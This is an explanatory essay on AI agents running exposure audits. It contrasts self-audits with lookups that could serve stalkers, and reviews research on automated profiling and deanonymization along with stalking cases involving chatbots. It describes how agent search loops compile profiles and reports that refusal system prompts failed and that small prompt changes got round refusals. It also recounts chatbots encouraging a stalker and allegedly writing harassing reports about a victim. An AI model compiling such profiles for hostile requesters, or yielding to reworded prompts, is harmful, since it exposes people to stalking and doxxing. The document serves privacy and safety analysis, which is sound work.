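# Exposure audits by AI agents: handling a request that may protect the user or endanger someone else

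## What an exposure audit is and why the requester matters

An exposure audit is a search that gathers what is publicly findable about one person into one report. The report may contain little more than a work biography and some race results, or it may include a home address, the names of relatives and an email account that turned up in a data breach. People run these searches on themselves to learn what they should take down. They also run them on other people, for reasons that range from serving court papers to stalking. The work used to take a person hours. An AI agent, a model that can search, open pages and take several steps towards a goal on its own, can now do it from a one-sentence request.

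In an invented example, an agent twice receives the request "find everything online about Dana Reyes and list it by source". The first time, Dana sends it because a stranger's messages have begun to mention her street. The second time, it comes from a former partner who does not know where she moved after she left him. Dana is the subject both times, meaning the person whose information the agent gathers, but the requester, the person who asks, is different. When the requester and subject are the same person, the search is a self-audit. When they differ, it is a third-party lookup, even if the subject has agreed to the search. The wording is the same both times, and an agent that does its job well will produce the same list.

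### Where the self-audit comes from

People audited their own online exposure before AI agents could do it for them. Digital-rights groups and newsrooms developed the practice in the 2010s for people facing online harassment, chiefly as a defence against doxxing, the publishing or passing on of someone's identifying details without consent, usually to expose them to harassment. The *Self-Doxing Guide* from Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that runs a security helpline, lists forerunners from 2015, including a Tactical Technology Collective page called *Self-Dox*. *How to Dox Yourself* (Kozinski and Kapur, 2019) is a tip sheet on finding and protecting one's own details, which two security specialists at The New York Times gave to journalists at a conference. The newspaper published its guide in February 2020 and pointed readers to a curriculum for people who train reporters. The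 journalism school at the City University of New York (CUNY) offers its readers the newspaper's privacy checklists alongside paid services that remove people from data brokers' sites.

The guides give much the same reasoning. Harassers mostly use easy, public methods, so the people they threaten can use them too ("ourselves, on ourselves", as Access Now puts it) and find the weak points first. *Why You Should Dox Yourself (Sort Of)*, from the writers' organisation PEN America, tells readers to take the position of someone mining their information for an attack, and offers steps that mirror a doxxer's. Access Now asks readers to start from whatever the attacker would already have, which may be a legal name, a face or only a pseudonym. An audit that did not imitate the attack would miss what the attack finds. Dana's search therefore resembles her former partner's in method as well as in wording.

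The methods belong to open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means collecting and analysing publicly available information for a purpose. Much of the information comes from people-search sites, data brokers that sell or show profiles of named individuals. According to ProPublica's *Remember Gamergate?*, these sites reveal details such as relatives, phone numbers, and current and past addresses. The guides differ on what counts as doxxing. Access Now applies the word to gathering the details, while PEN America's field manual on online harassment describes posting them in a public forum. By PEN America's usage, a stalker who compiles a file and keeps it to himself has not doxxed anyone. But an agent that compiles the file for him has passed on the subject's details without her consent, which meets the definition given above.

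Access Now also invites readers to wonder why anyone would "spend hours of their time" tracking them. That question made sense when the time required deterred people, but *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent needs under $3 and ten minutes to build a profile. The paper describes its program both as an auditing tool that shows people their own exposure and as an emulation of an adversary, and the program runs the same way for either purpose. Researchers have been slow to study this kind of profiling. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 0.2 per cent, two or three papers, dealt with using models to collect a person's scattered public details.

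### How harmless facts add up

Suppose a running club's website says its Thursday group leaves from the east gate of a park at half past six. A results page from a local race lists Dana as a member of the club. On a public profile, she has posted a photograph of a canal path, captioned as her walk home after Thursday training. Someone who combines these can work out that Dana walks along a particular path, probably alone, at about eight o'clock every Thursday, even though none of them gives her address and she would not worry about any one of them.

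This is aggregation, which means combining scattered facts so that together they reveal more than any one of them did. In the legal scholar Daniel Solove's 2006 definition, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, combined bits of data "begin to form a portrait of a person". *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) retells an older example from another legal scholar, Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party lets slip that the first person whose confession he ever heard admitted to a murder. A guest then greets the priest and mentions that he was the first to confess to him. Anyone who heard both remarks can now identify the murderer, though neither remark was enough alone. In a modern example from Chen and colleagues, a student blacks out her name on a notice that a conference has accepted her paper. Her own remarks about food near campus, combined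 with the conference's public list of papers, are enough to recover her name.

An exposure audit can affect someone's privacy even if everything in the report was already public. American courts, however, have mostly reasoned that compiling public information discloses nothing. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, calls this the "secrecy paradigm", the view that a thing is no longer private once any part of the public has seen it. He has long treated the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) as a rare exception. A television correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for a businessman's rap sheet, its summary of a person's arrests and convictions, so far as the contents were matters of public record. The Court refused the request because it saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching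 courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in a single place. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it reasoned similarly about long-term records of a person's movements, even though they took place in public.

Neither ruling governs what a private company's agent may compile. The 1989 decision interpreted one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and the Court noted that whether one person could sue another for invasion of privacy was a separate question. *Carpenter* limits the police. But both rulings refute the claim that compiling adds nothing, which is the part of the objection that matters here.

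### Contextual integrity

Aggregation explains why the finished list is more dangerous than its parts, but not why the same list is harmless and even useful in Dana's hands. Contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, explains that better. It defines privacy as the flow of personal information in keeping with the norms of its context. Patients describe their symptoms to doctors and tenants show landlords what they earn without any loss of privacy. Privacy is violated when information moves in a way that the norms of the setting do not allow.

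A norm of this kind has five parameters. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Interactive Glossary* defines them as the person the information is about, the actor who sends it, the actor who receives it, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition governing the flow. Consent is the most familiar transmission principle. Others are notice, confidentiality, reciprocity, purchase and a judge's warrant. Nissenbaum insists on a value for all five, because a description that leaves one out is ambiguous and people will fill the gap differently. Here are the two requests about Dana with all five values specified.

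| Parameter | Dana asks | Her former partner asks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana | Dana |
| Sender | The agent, drawing on public pages | The agent, drawing on public pages |
| Information type | Addresses, relatives, accounts, photographs, routines | Addresses, relatives, accounts, photographs, routines |
| Recipient | Dana | The man she left |
| Transmission principle | At the subject's own request | Without the subject's knowledge or consent |

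Only the last two rows differ between the columns. The second row could be filled in differently. Chen and colleagues, who apply the same scheme to a stranger building a profile, count the original publisher as the sender, such as a university that announced a scholarship. For them, the violation is reusing material that was published for a limited purpose. Their reading doesn't change the comparison, because the publishers are also the same in both columns.

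The analyst then compares the flow with the norms of its context. The flow may conform to them, breach one, or fall under none, which the glossary calls a lacuna. Dana's self-audit conforms, because it is hard to think of a norm against a person learning what strangers can read about her. The former partner's lookup is a breach. Before condemning a breach, the analyst evaluates the interests at stake, wider moral and political values, and the purposes that the context serves, because Nissenbaum wants to leave room for new practices that turn out better than old customs. The former partner's search does badly on every count. Dana has a strong interest in his not finding her, and he has no competing claim.

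*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an open dispute over whether the theory should be revised, supplemented or replaced for AI agents. An agent may turn one instruction into actions across many services and contexts, and the most sceptical view is that there is not yet a space with well-defined norms for judging those actions. This seems too strong for Dana's case, because the norms between people who have parted are old and apply whatever tool one of them uses. The sceptical view is more convincing where norms are less settled, such as when someone has an agent compile a full profile of a stranger before a first date. Few people could say what the norm is there.

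A second difficulty is that an agent can tell from the request whom the information is about and what type it is, but may have only the requester's word for who will receive it, on what terms, and for what use. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add the recipient's use of the information as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Lookups support his view, since someone can use the same address to deliver a summons or to lie in wait.

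### The contrast with dangerous content

AI developers have long dealt with dual-use questions, whose answers can serve both good and bad ends. Chemistry is the usual example. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them, so a developer can rank chemical knowledge by the harm it would do and have the model withhold the most dangerous information from everyone. This inconveniences some defence chemists, but most other people don't want that information anyway.

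The same policy fails for an exposure audit. If the findings are ranked by sensitivity, Dana's home address comes out near the top, but it is also the finding she most needs to see, because it is the one most worth removing. She knows her own address but doesn't know that a certain site displays it. Her former partner doesn't know the address, so he could use the same line in the report to find her.

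The contrast is one of degree. Intent matters in chemistry too, and some of what an audit finds, such as a published conference talk, would be harmless no matter who had it. Still, learning to recognise dangerous text does little to help a model tell these two requests apart.

### Requesters who are neither subject nor stalker

People other than subjects and stalkers also request exposure audits, which complicates the agent's task. In 1989 the Supreme Court listed ordinary reasons for wanting a stranger's file: to write a news story, to decide whether to hire him, rent him a house or lend him money, or "simply to confirm or deny a suspicion". Agents can expect requests made for all of these reasons and several others.

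Some requesters act on the subject's behalf. A parent may want to know what a child's accounts reveal, and contextual integrity allows for this because a guardian may give the consent that a norm requires. But a parent whom a court has barred from contact could send the same request. Advocates for survivors of domestic abuse search on a client's behalf and with her agreement, so their lookups serve nearly the same purpose as self-audits. Their requests still look alarming because a third party is asking whether anyone can find a woman who is in hiding.

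Corporate security teams also say they act for the subject, though it is less certain that they consulted the subject. The threat they face is real. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) reviews eight attack campaigns, several of which began with attackers posing as recruiters or journalists to approach people whose profiles they had studied. Casoria and Romano built their own profiling system partly so that defenders could assess their exposure before an adversary does. But an employer that commissions such an audit may also learn things about its staff's private lives that it has no legitimate reason to know.

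Other requesters have interests that conflict with the subject's. Journalists investigate people who have not consented and often would not, and the justification is the public's interest in the story. A process server, who delivers court papers, may be looking for someone who is avoiding him, and he needs the same thing a stalker needs, a current address. Chen and colleagues count headhunting firms that screen candidates in bulk as possible adversaries, along with people who profile others to harass them.

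People checking a date usually want much less. They want to know whether the name is real and whether the person has a history of violence, and they don't need the address. Looking up other people has also been part of defensive practice. Access Now's guide for people under threat recommends looking up someone known only from the internet before trusting them, for instance before admitting them to a private mailing list.

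The FBI's partial answer to this variety was to give a rap sheet to the person it described and refuse nearly everyone else, while Congress opened the files to banks, the securities industry and the nuclear-power industry one class at a time. The Court upheld the general refusal for rap sheets as a category. It held that the statute did not allow a requester's identity or purpose to count, so a neighbour could demand anything the press received. Applied to exposure audits, the FBI's rule would keep Dana's new address from her former partner. It would also turn away her advocate, unless someone drew up a list of exceptions like the one Congress wrote for rap sheets. The rule would work only if the agent could tell whether the person typing as Dana was Dana.

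## What agents can find out about a person, and at what cost

An agent that mistakes Dana's former partner for Dana gives him whatever it can find, so the harm depends on how much agents can find and how cheaply. In 2024 experiments, models with a search tool could collect professors' office phone numbers. Models from 2025 could assemble sixty or more correct facts about a person for a few dollars, and by early 2026 researchers had used them to identify the people behind many pseudonymous accounts. However, most of the people in these experiments were easy to find, and some of the samples were very small.

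### The search loop

The systems have different components but run much the same loop. The program starts from a name, sometimes with an employer or university attached. A model writes search queries, reads the short extracts that come back, and discards those that look irrelevant or repeat what it already has. It opens the remaining pages, extracts individual facts and checks whether each page is about the right person. Then it updates the profile, notes what is still missing and writes new queries based on what it found. IcebergExplorer, the program that Chen and colleagues built for *Profiling for Pennies*, runs this loop up to five times. At the end of each round, it also tries to infer facts that no single page contains, such as a weekly routine.

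The checking is necessary because people share names and web pages go out of date. Suppose the search for Dana turns up a race result, the practice of a dentist who is also named Dana Reyes, and a staff page from Dana's former employer. A program that kept everything would wrongly record that Dana is a dentist and still works for that employer. IcebergExplorer instead compares each new finding with the profile so far, then adds it, replaces an older fact with it, or deletes a fact that it refutes.

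This kind of sorting made the work slow for people. Lin, Pi and colleagues point out in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that older OSINT tools had already automated much of the collecting by querying many sources at once. An analyst still had to work out which results concerned the same person, reconcile conflicting results and write the report.

Lin and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built a pipeline that does all of this from a name alone. In February 2026 they ran it on ten consenting people, with and without the stage that merges duplicates and settles conflicts. That stage reduced the share of fields with contradictory values in the finished profiles from 42 per cent to 18 per cent. The full pipeline got 81 per cent of its claims right and took 1.5 hours per person. An analyst working by hand got 95 per cent right, with no contradictions,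 in 4.2 hours.

These numbers are tentative, since Lin and colleagues call their findings qualitative and their results preliminary. They describe one of their two results tables as a place for metrics "once the final evaluation runs are locked". Their account of what went wrong is probably more useful. One profile contained traces of several American and European universities that the program could not reconcile into a single educational history. It also included a job at a start-up, based only on a repost on a professional network. A human analyst would struggle with these too, but would be more likely to notice the problem.

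### Thirty researchers and three PhD students

In the first experiments, agents collected much less than a profile. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested the commercial models of July 2024. They asked for the names, email addresses, phone numbers, office addresses and web pages of computer science professors at ten leading universities. With tools for searching and opening web pages, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 570 professors and the email addresses of 95.9 per cent of them. Each task took under ten seconds and cost about two cents. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused. But an agent that collects these details does little more than copy a directory, because universities publish most of them so that people can reach their staff.

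For a harder task, Chen and colleagues picked thirty people at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference and, with their consent, gave IcebergExplorer only each person's full name and main affiliation. Three computer science PhD students, whom the paper calls human experts, profiled the same people for comparison. Annotators then checked by hand every fact the program had reported. The table gives averages per person for the four models that ran the program and for the students.

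| Who searched | Facts reported | Share correct | Time | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 Coder | 19.2 | 78% | 2 minutes | 17% |
| PhD students | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes | none |

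The paper's headline figures, under $3 and within ten minutes, come from different runs. The run that Chen and colleagues priced at under $3 used Gemini 2.5 Pro and took about 21 minutes. GPT-4o took five minutes, but they give no price for it.

The students took no longer than the Gemini run but found far fewer correct facts, about 15 against roughly 89. This comparison probably overstates the program's advantage, because PhD students in computer science are not professional investigators, and someone with a whole day would have found more than they did in 18 minutes. With Gemini, the program also found a genuine photograph of the right person in 83 per cent of cases, against 40 per cent for the students.

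The program made mistakes that the students did not. At 93 per cent accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, and the GPT-4.1 profiles contained about 21. These errors are mostly a nuisance in a self-audit, because the subject can see which entries are wrong. But a requester looking up someone else may not be able to tell, and a wrong address could lead an angry requester to a stranger's home.

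The facts also differ in sensitivity. Most of what the program found concerned people's accomplishments and their public accounts. In a separate survey, Chen and colleagues asked sixty people to rate the sensitivity of different kinds of information from 1 to 7. Accomplishments scored 3.1, health and finances 7.0, and location, including home address, 6.9. IcebergExplorer found hardly anything about health or money, but it did find locations, about 87 per cent of them correct across the four models. The typical profile of 96 facts was therefore less intimate than its length suggests, but one correct home address could do Dana more harm than the other 95 facts together.

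### Volunteers who checked their own profiles

Researchers are unusually easy to trace because their job involves publishing under their own names. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second study with thirty volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked what the program found about them. With GPT-4.1, the program refused none of the thirty runs and produced about 68 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers confirmed 92 per cent of the facts.

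That is a third fewer facts than the same model found about the researchers, as one would expect. The higher accuracy is more surprising, because outside checkers accepted only 79 per cent of GPT-4.1's facts in the first study. One possible reason is that people can confirm facts about themselves that a stranger cannot. If so, the first study understated the program's accuracy.

The most worrying result concerned a volunteer who ran a public account about a hobby. No single post revealed much, but from all the posts together the program inferred the volunteer's weekly travel between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of income. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was deeply shocked. The same kind of aggregation could reveal Dana's Thursday walk, but here a program combined the details without anyone telling it what to look for.

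Three quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them said it was beyond their control. But Chen and colleagues used the program's evidence to help volunteers send erasure requests to publishers and platforms, and some of the material was removed. The program thus served as both a simulated attack and a working self-audit, and 80 per cent of the volunteers supported the audit.

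The two studies cover only sixty people. Chen and colleagues say that about half of their participants were scholars, and they treat the results as a likely upper bound on exposure. Volunteers may also differ from people who would refuse such a search, since people with something to hide have good reason not to take part. Lin and colleagues had trouble recruiting even ten people, because candidates worried about how the team would collect and keep their data. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find more or refuse more often, so the fact counts and refusal rates may be out of date.

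### Starting from a pseudonym

A search can also start from a pseudonym, and two studies from 2026 test how much protection one gives.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoProfiler, a system that reads everything a pseudonymous account has posted and infers what it can about the owner. It divides the work among four agents, an idea borrowed from how police profile offenders. One plans, another retrieves posts, and a third extracts personal details, giving its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The fourth merges the results and removes contradictions.

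Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on 250 very active members of a large discussion site, who had each written an average of 857 posts and comments in the first five months of 2024. It inferred about 86 attributes per person. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 attributes and agreed with every one that had a confidence score of 4 or 5, which was 98 per cent of the sample. Nobody knew who the users were, so the researchers could check the attributes only against the posts. The result shows that the program read the posts much as a careful person would. If a user had lied about her age, the program would have got it wrong and the researchers would have missed the error.

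Fewer than 5 per cent of these users had revealed an explicit identifier, but they revealed identifying details indirectly. In one example, which the researchers altered to protect the user's identity, a user doubts he would fit into a small sports car and mentions his height. To see whether such remarks could identify anyone, Du and colleagues took the ten most identifiable users and searched by hand for matching people on a professional networking site. They narrowed each user down to five candidates or fewer, and one user to a single candidate. Attributes from simpler extraction methods left between 32 and 620 candidates for the same users. The single candidate also matched on age and language, which suggests but does not prove that it was the right person.

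On a second set of accounts, AutoProfiler took thirty seconds and cost $0.59 per profile, using GPT-4 at June 2024 prices. Du and colleagues estimate that the same work takes a person about an hour and costs $30, which makes the program 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper. The estimate is rough because they did the manual work themselves and assumed the hourly rate. The accounts in this set also had fewer posts than those in the first, with an average of 123.

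AutoProfiler builds a profile but has no automatic step for naming the person, which Du and colleagues left out partly on ethical grounds. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested that step in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 members of a technology forum whose identities they could verify because the members had linked to their own professional profiles, and removed the names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search correctly named 226 of the 338. When it made a guess, it was right about nine times in ten, and each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

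People who link a forum account to their real name are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. Their only test on people whose identities had been withheld was smaller. It used partly redacted transcripts, released by Anthropic, of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The team tried the agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of those to be correct, though they could not be certain. Lermen's plain-language summary of the study, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, gives the result as 9 out of 125, which understates the success rate because the team tried only 33.

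A third experiment is closer to what a stalker might want. It starts from a known person and looks for that person's pseudonymous account among about 89,000. The researchers used a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting an agent choose its own. A model summarises each account, a similarity search produces a shortlist, and stronger models pick the best match or give no answer. When the researchers restricted the system's guesses so that 99 per cent were right, it still found 45 per cent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older statistical method.

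A larger pool of candidates gave surprisingly little protection. When the system was set so that 90 per cent of its guesses were right, it found 68 per cent of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45 per cent among a million, though this assumes the trend continues well beyond their data.

People who wrote less were better protected. In a test on film discussions, the researchers split each person's comments into two accounts and had the system try to match them. At the same level of caution, it succeeded for 3 per cent of people who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Du and colleagues found the same tendency, inferring 28 attributes for users with fewer than 300 comments and 99 for those with more than 800.

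### Refusals and guardrails

The obvious defence is for agents to refuse such requests. To test whether they do, Chen and colleagues asked commercial chatbots to profile the same thirty researchers in several modes.

| Mode | Runs refused |
|---|---|
| No web search | DeepSeek V3 0%, GPT-4o 10%, Doubao 70%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%, Qwen3 Coder 97% |
| Web search | 0% for all five products tested |
| Web search and extended reasoning | 0% for all five products tested |
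| Deep research, a long search that the product plans itself | Gemini 2.5 Pro 100%, the other four 0% |

The models refused most often without web search, when they had little to reveal and at most 7 per cent of the facts they offered about these people were correct. With web search, the refusals stopped, except in Gemini's deep-research mode. Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in 2024. Without web tools, GPT-4o and Claude declined to write some social media posts in a professor's name, but with a search tool the models wrote all of them.

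Models that complied did not always produce useful profiles. With search on, 71 per cent of GPT-4o's facts were correct, but only 3 per cent of DeepSeek V3's. Later products may be stricter. When Lin and colleagues asked Claude and ChatGPT's deep-research mode for profiles in February 2026, the assistants often refused, even though the request said the subject had consented. Lin and colleagues do not report the refusal rate, and they worded their request differently from Chen and colleagues, so the two results do not establish a trend.

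Chen and colleagues then tried to make IcebergExplorer's models refuse by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before any request. It forbade the models to identify or profile a private individual or to infer sensitive details. The researchers tested four models at four stages of the loop, with hundreds of trials per stage. The instruction blocked nothing, except that GPT-4o failed to complete about 7 per cent of the trials at the reasoning stage. That figure may overstate the effect, because the researchers counted garbled output as a successful defence. Text that subjects might plant on a personal page to protect themselves by confusing the program worked in at most 0.23 per cent of trials.

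The likely reason is that no single step looks like profiling. In one call the model scores an extract for relevance, and in another it updates a list of facts. Lermen and colleagues note that the summarising, searching and ranking in their own system also resemble ordinary use. Lermen adds that some agents refused during the tests, but that small changes to the prompt got round the refusals. Openly released models are even harder to control, because anyone can remove their safeguards and run them unmonitored.

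These failures concern custom programs that hide the purpose of the work from the model. An agent told to "find everything online about Dana Reyes" has a much better chance of recognising the task because the request states it in full. The guardrail test also covered only a written instruction, not monitoring across a series of calls or models trained to recognise profiling. Still, an agent's refusal can stop the larger number of requesters who would only type a sentence, but not those who can write or find a program.

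### The objection that it was already public

Each of these systems worked from pages that their owners or publishers had made available. An agent may still add risk by compiling them, even though the former partner could have read the same pages himself. Refusing may therefore protect someone as well as inconvenience honest requesters.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the models make an investigation cheaper, not that they find clues a skilled investigator would miss. The models save almost nothing on facts that anyone would find with a first search, such as a job title or a published talk, and an agent that withheld those facts would protect nobody.

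For the rest of a profile, the saving is large. At the $30 an hour that Du and colleagues assume, the PhD students' 18 minutes cost about $9, or 60 cents per fact. The Gemini run cost under $3, or about three cents per correct fact. Profiling a thousand people would take the students some 300 hours, while the program could do it unattended for under $3,000. A fraudster who would never research a thousand targets by hand might well pay that.

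In 1989 the Supreme Court used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that people get when records about them are public but scattered. Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer rely on it. Contrary to the objection, this protection was worth something even though it never made anything secret, because the time needed to search kept most people from looking.

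Cost is a weaker reply to the objection in the case of Dana's former partner. He has one target and may be glad to spend every evening on her, so saving $6 means nothing to him. But he might lack skill, which the agent supplies. The agent can also give him information that was never public. The program had to infer the volunteer's travel routine and family home because they did not appear on any page. The objection covers only the facts an agent copies, not the conclusions it draws, which can include the ones a stalker most wants.

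Calling information "public" can also wrongly imply that the subject chose to publish it. Three quarters of the volunteers in the second study found something they had not agreed to make public. Universities and other institutions had published much of the material about the researchers in the first study, usually to celebrate or advertise something.

People disagree, however, about whether systematic profiling from public data invades privacy. When Chen and colleagues asked sixty people directly, the answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion". But the survey also described six situations in which a stranger gathers information, including dating, online gaming and communication between neighbours, and there the participants rated the invasion as worse when the stranger inferred details than when he found them, and worst when he combined several sources.

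The two results are compatible, because someone can think it acceptable for a stranger to read anything public and still object to what the stranger learns by combining it. The direct question also did not say why the stranger wanted the profile, and contextual integrity predicts that people will assume different reasons. The split cannot support much more interpretation than this, since the participants were recruited through university mailing lists and academic networks, and more than two thirds were men.

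The risk of reporting a fact therefore depends much less on whether it is public than on how much work the requester would have needed to find it alone. He could find Dana's conference talk with one search, but her new address might take him weeks, or he might never find it. An agent that reports both in the same list makes them equally easy to get.

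## How lookups have harmed people

People used lookups to find and attack others well before AI agents existed. In most of the stalking cases documented since chatbots arrived, the AI contributed by encouraging the stalker, writing documents for him to use against the victim, or giving strangers an address he had supplied, not by finding her. News reports often say only that AI "helped" a stalker, without separating these roles. The difference matters because refusing to run a search would prevent only the harm that comes from searching.

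| Case | What the AI did | How the perpetrator could find the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota lawmakers, 2025 | No reported role | People-search sites, property records or an official web page |
| Brett Dadig, 2025 | Encouraged him and suggested gyms | He met many of the women in person |
| James Florence, 2008–2024 | Could give a victim's address to strangers | He knew the women |
| California lawsuit, 2026 | Allegedly wrote reports attacking a former girlfriend | He had been her partner |
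| Florida threats, 2026 | Received his plans, which the company reported | He had been her partner |
| Meta AI, 2026 | Offered to identify a child, then did | No attacker reported |

### Attackers who used people-search sites

Early on 14 June 2025, a gunman dressed as a police officer killed Minnesota state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home. He also shot and wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife. The suspect went to four lawmakers' homes that night, according to an FBI affidavit (an investigator's sworn statement) cited in FOX 9's *Minnesota lawmaker shootings* (2025). Federal prosecutors charged Vance Boelter with the murders.

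Police found notebooks in the car of the man accused of killing Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman. According to The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025), one list named 11 data brokers and noted which were free and how much information each needed to return a detailed result. Other pages named more than 45 state and federal officials. Hortman's home address was next to her name, and the notes also included her husband's first name.

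This is strong evidence that Boelter planned to use people-search sites, but weaker evidence that he found any particular address through one. In the passages The Record quotes, the FBI agent wrote that the preparations "included identifying several websites" for finding addresses and relatives, but did not trace any address to a site. A briefing sheet from the privacy group EPIC (2025) goes further, stating that court documents show he used such sites to find the lawmakers' homes. He also had other ways to find addresses. Hoffman had published his on his legislative website, as a Washington Post article reprinted in Newstalk ZB's *Minnesota shooting targeting political figures renews calls for online privacy laws* points out, and one of Boelter's own notes observed that most American property records are public. The link between a lookup and a killing is clearer in the 1999 case of Amy Boyer,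 whose killer had bought her workplace address from an information broker.

Boelter's notes on the brokers show that he had compared sources and worked out what each one required, which is the kind of work an agent now does for its user. At the rates that Chen and colleagues measured with Gemini, profiling 45 people would cost less than $135 and take about 16 hours of unattended running. But Boelter was patient enough to do the work by hand, so an agent might have saved him time without changing what he did.

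An exposure audit could have shown a lawmaker which sites displayed her address. Getting it removed would have been harder because neither the federal government nor most states required brokers to take down officials' details on request, The Record reported at the time.

### Chatbots in the Dadig and Florence prosecutions

Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, harassed 11 women from five states between May and November 2025. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, talked about breaking their jaws and fingers, and posted their names and locations online. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026 (Department of Justice, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026). In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026).

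The prosecutors wrote that Dadig relied on a chatbot's advice while he was stalking the women. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* quotes the indictment's description of that advice. Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". He said it encouraged him to continue his podcast because attracting "haters" meant money. When he asked about his future wife, it suggested he might meet her at a gym. He also said it told him to keep messaging women and to visit places where the "wife type" gathers.

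The reported conduct in Dadig's case does not involve looking anyone up. Ward, in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*, reports that he met several of the women at fitness centres. He met another at an event and, the following Monday, appeared at the Pilates studio where she worked. A third was a nurse at a hospital where he was a patient. The prosecutors' public summaries do not explain how he learned where the women lived or attribute it to ChatGPT. He revealed the women's details to his audience himself.

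Much of the evidence about ChatGPT's replies is also second-hand, since it comes from Dadig's podcast. The prosecutors carefully wrote that he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement" to continue. *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* (2025), an entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, is less careful and gives the chatbot a "pivotal role in enabling and reinforcing" what he did. The quoted replies, if Dadig repeated them accurately, support "reinforcing" but not "enabling", because they give no reason to think that he could not or would not have done it otherwise.

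James Florence himself gave his chatbots a victim's address. He pleaded guilty in Boston in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. In the Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admits using one woman's name, image and personal details to create at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. If a stranger chatting with one of these imitations of her asked where she lived, the chatbot could reply with her real address and an invitation to come over.

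This was doxxing through a new channel. The chatbot's own effect is hard to measure because Florence had also posted the woman's details on at least 15 websites. She received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers, any of whom might have found her through a chatbot or one of the other pages. The statement lists her address as an example of information the chatbot could reveal, but doesn't link it to any particular visitor.

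Florence targeted women he knew, some of them close friends or family, so he had little need to search for them. He broke into their accounts to get more material. He had also set up alerts on a data-aggregating website to tell him whenever the biographical details of two of the women changed. These alerts are the closest thing to an exposure audit in the statement, and they did not involve AI.

His campaign began in 2008, about 15 years before the first of these chatbots, and by the early 2010s he was impersonating women and publishing their addresses. The Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) counts more than a dozen victims. AI tools later gave him more ways to humiliate them, including fake sexual images.

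### Later cases involving former partners

In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco. Her lawyers' *Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2026) alleges that after she ended their relationship, her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of psychological reports about her that imitated clinical assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96 per cent and her 26 per cent. He allegedly sent out the reports to humiliate and isolate her, and the harassment reached her elderly parents, oldest friends and professional contacts.

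The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed two chances to intervene. OpenAI's automated system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 over suspected weapons content, but an employee restored it after a review. In November, Doe reported him to the company as her stalker. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Poritz, 2026) reports that after she sued, OpenAI suspended the accounts it had identified, and a judge said the man's account would stay blocked.

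This case shows how easily the AI's role can be confused. An IBTimes UK article is headlined *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, but Doe's lawyers describe no search for her whereabouts in their summary of the case. They accuse ChatGPT of feeding a delusion and producing the documents that her stalker sent to other people. Refusing to find addresses would not have prevented that. The allegations are also unproven. Doe has no direct access to the chat logs, so her lawyers rely on the reports the stalker sent her, his descriptions of the conversations and emails on which he copied her.

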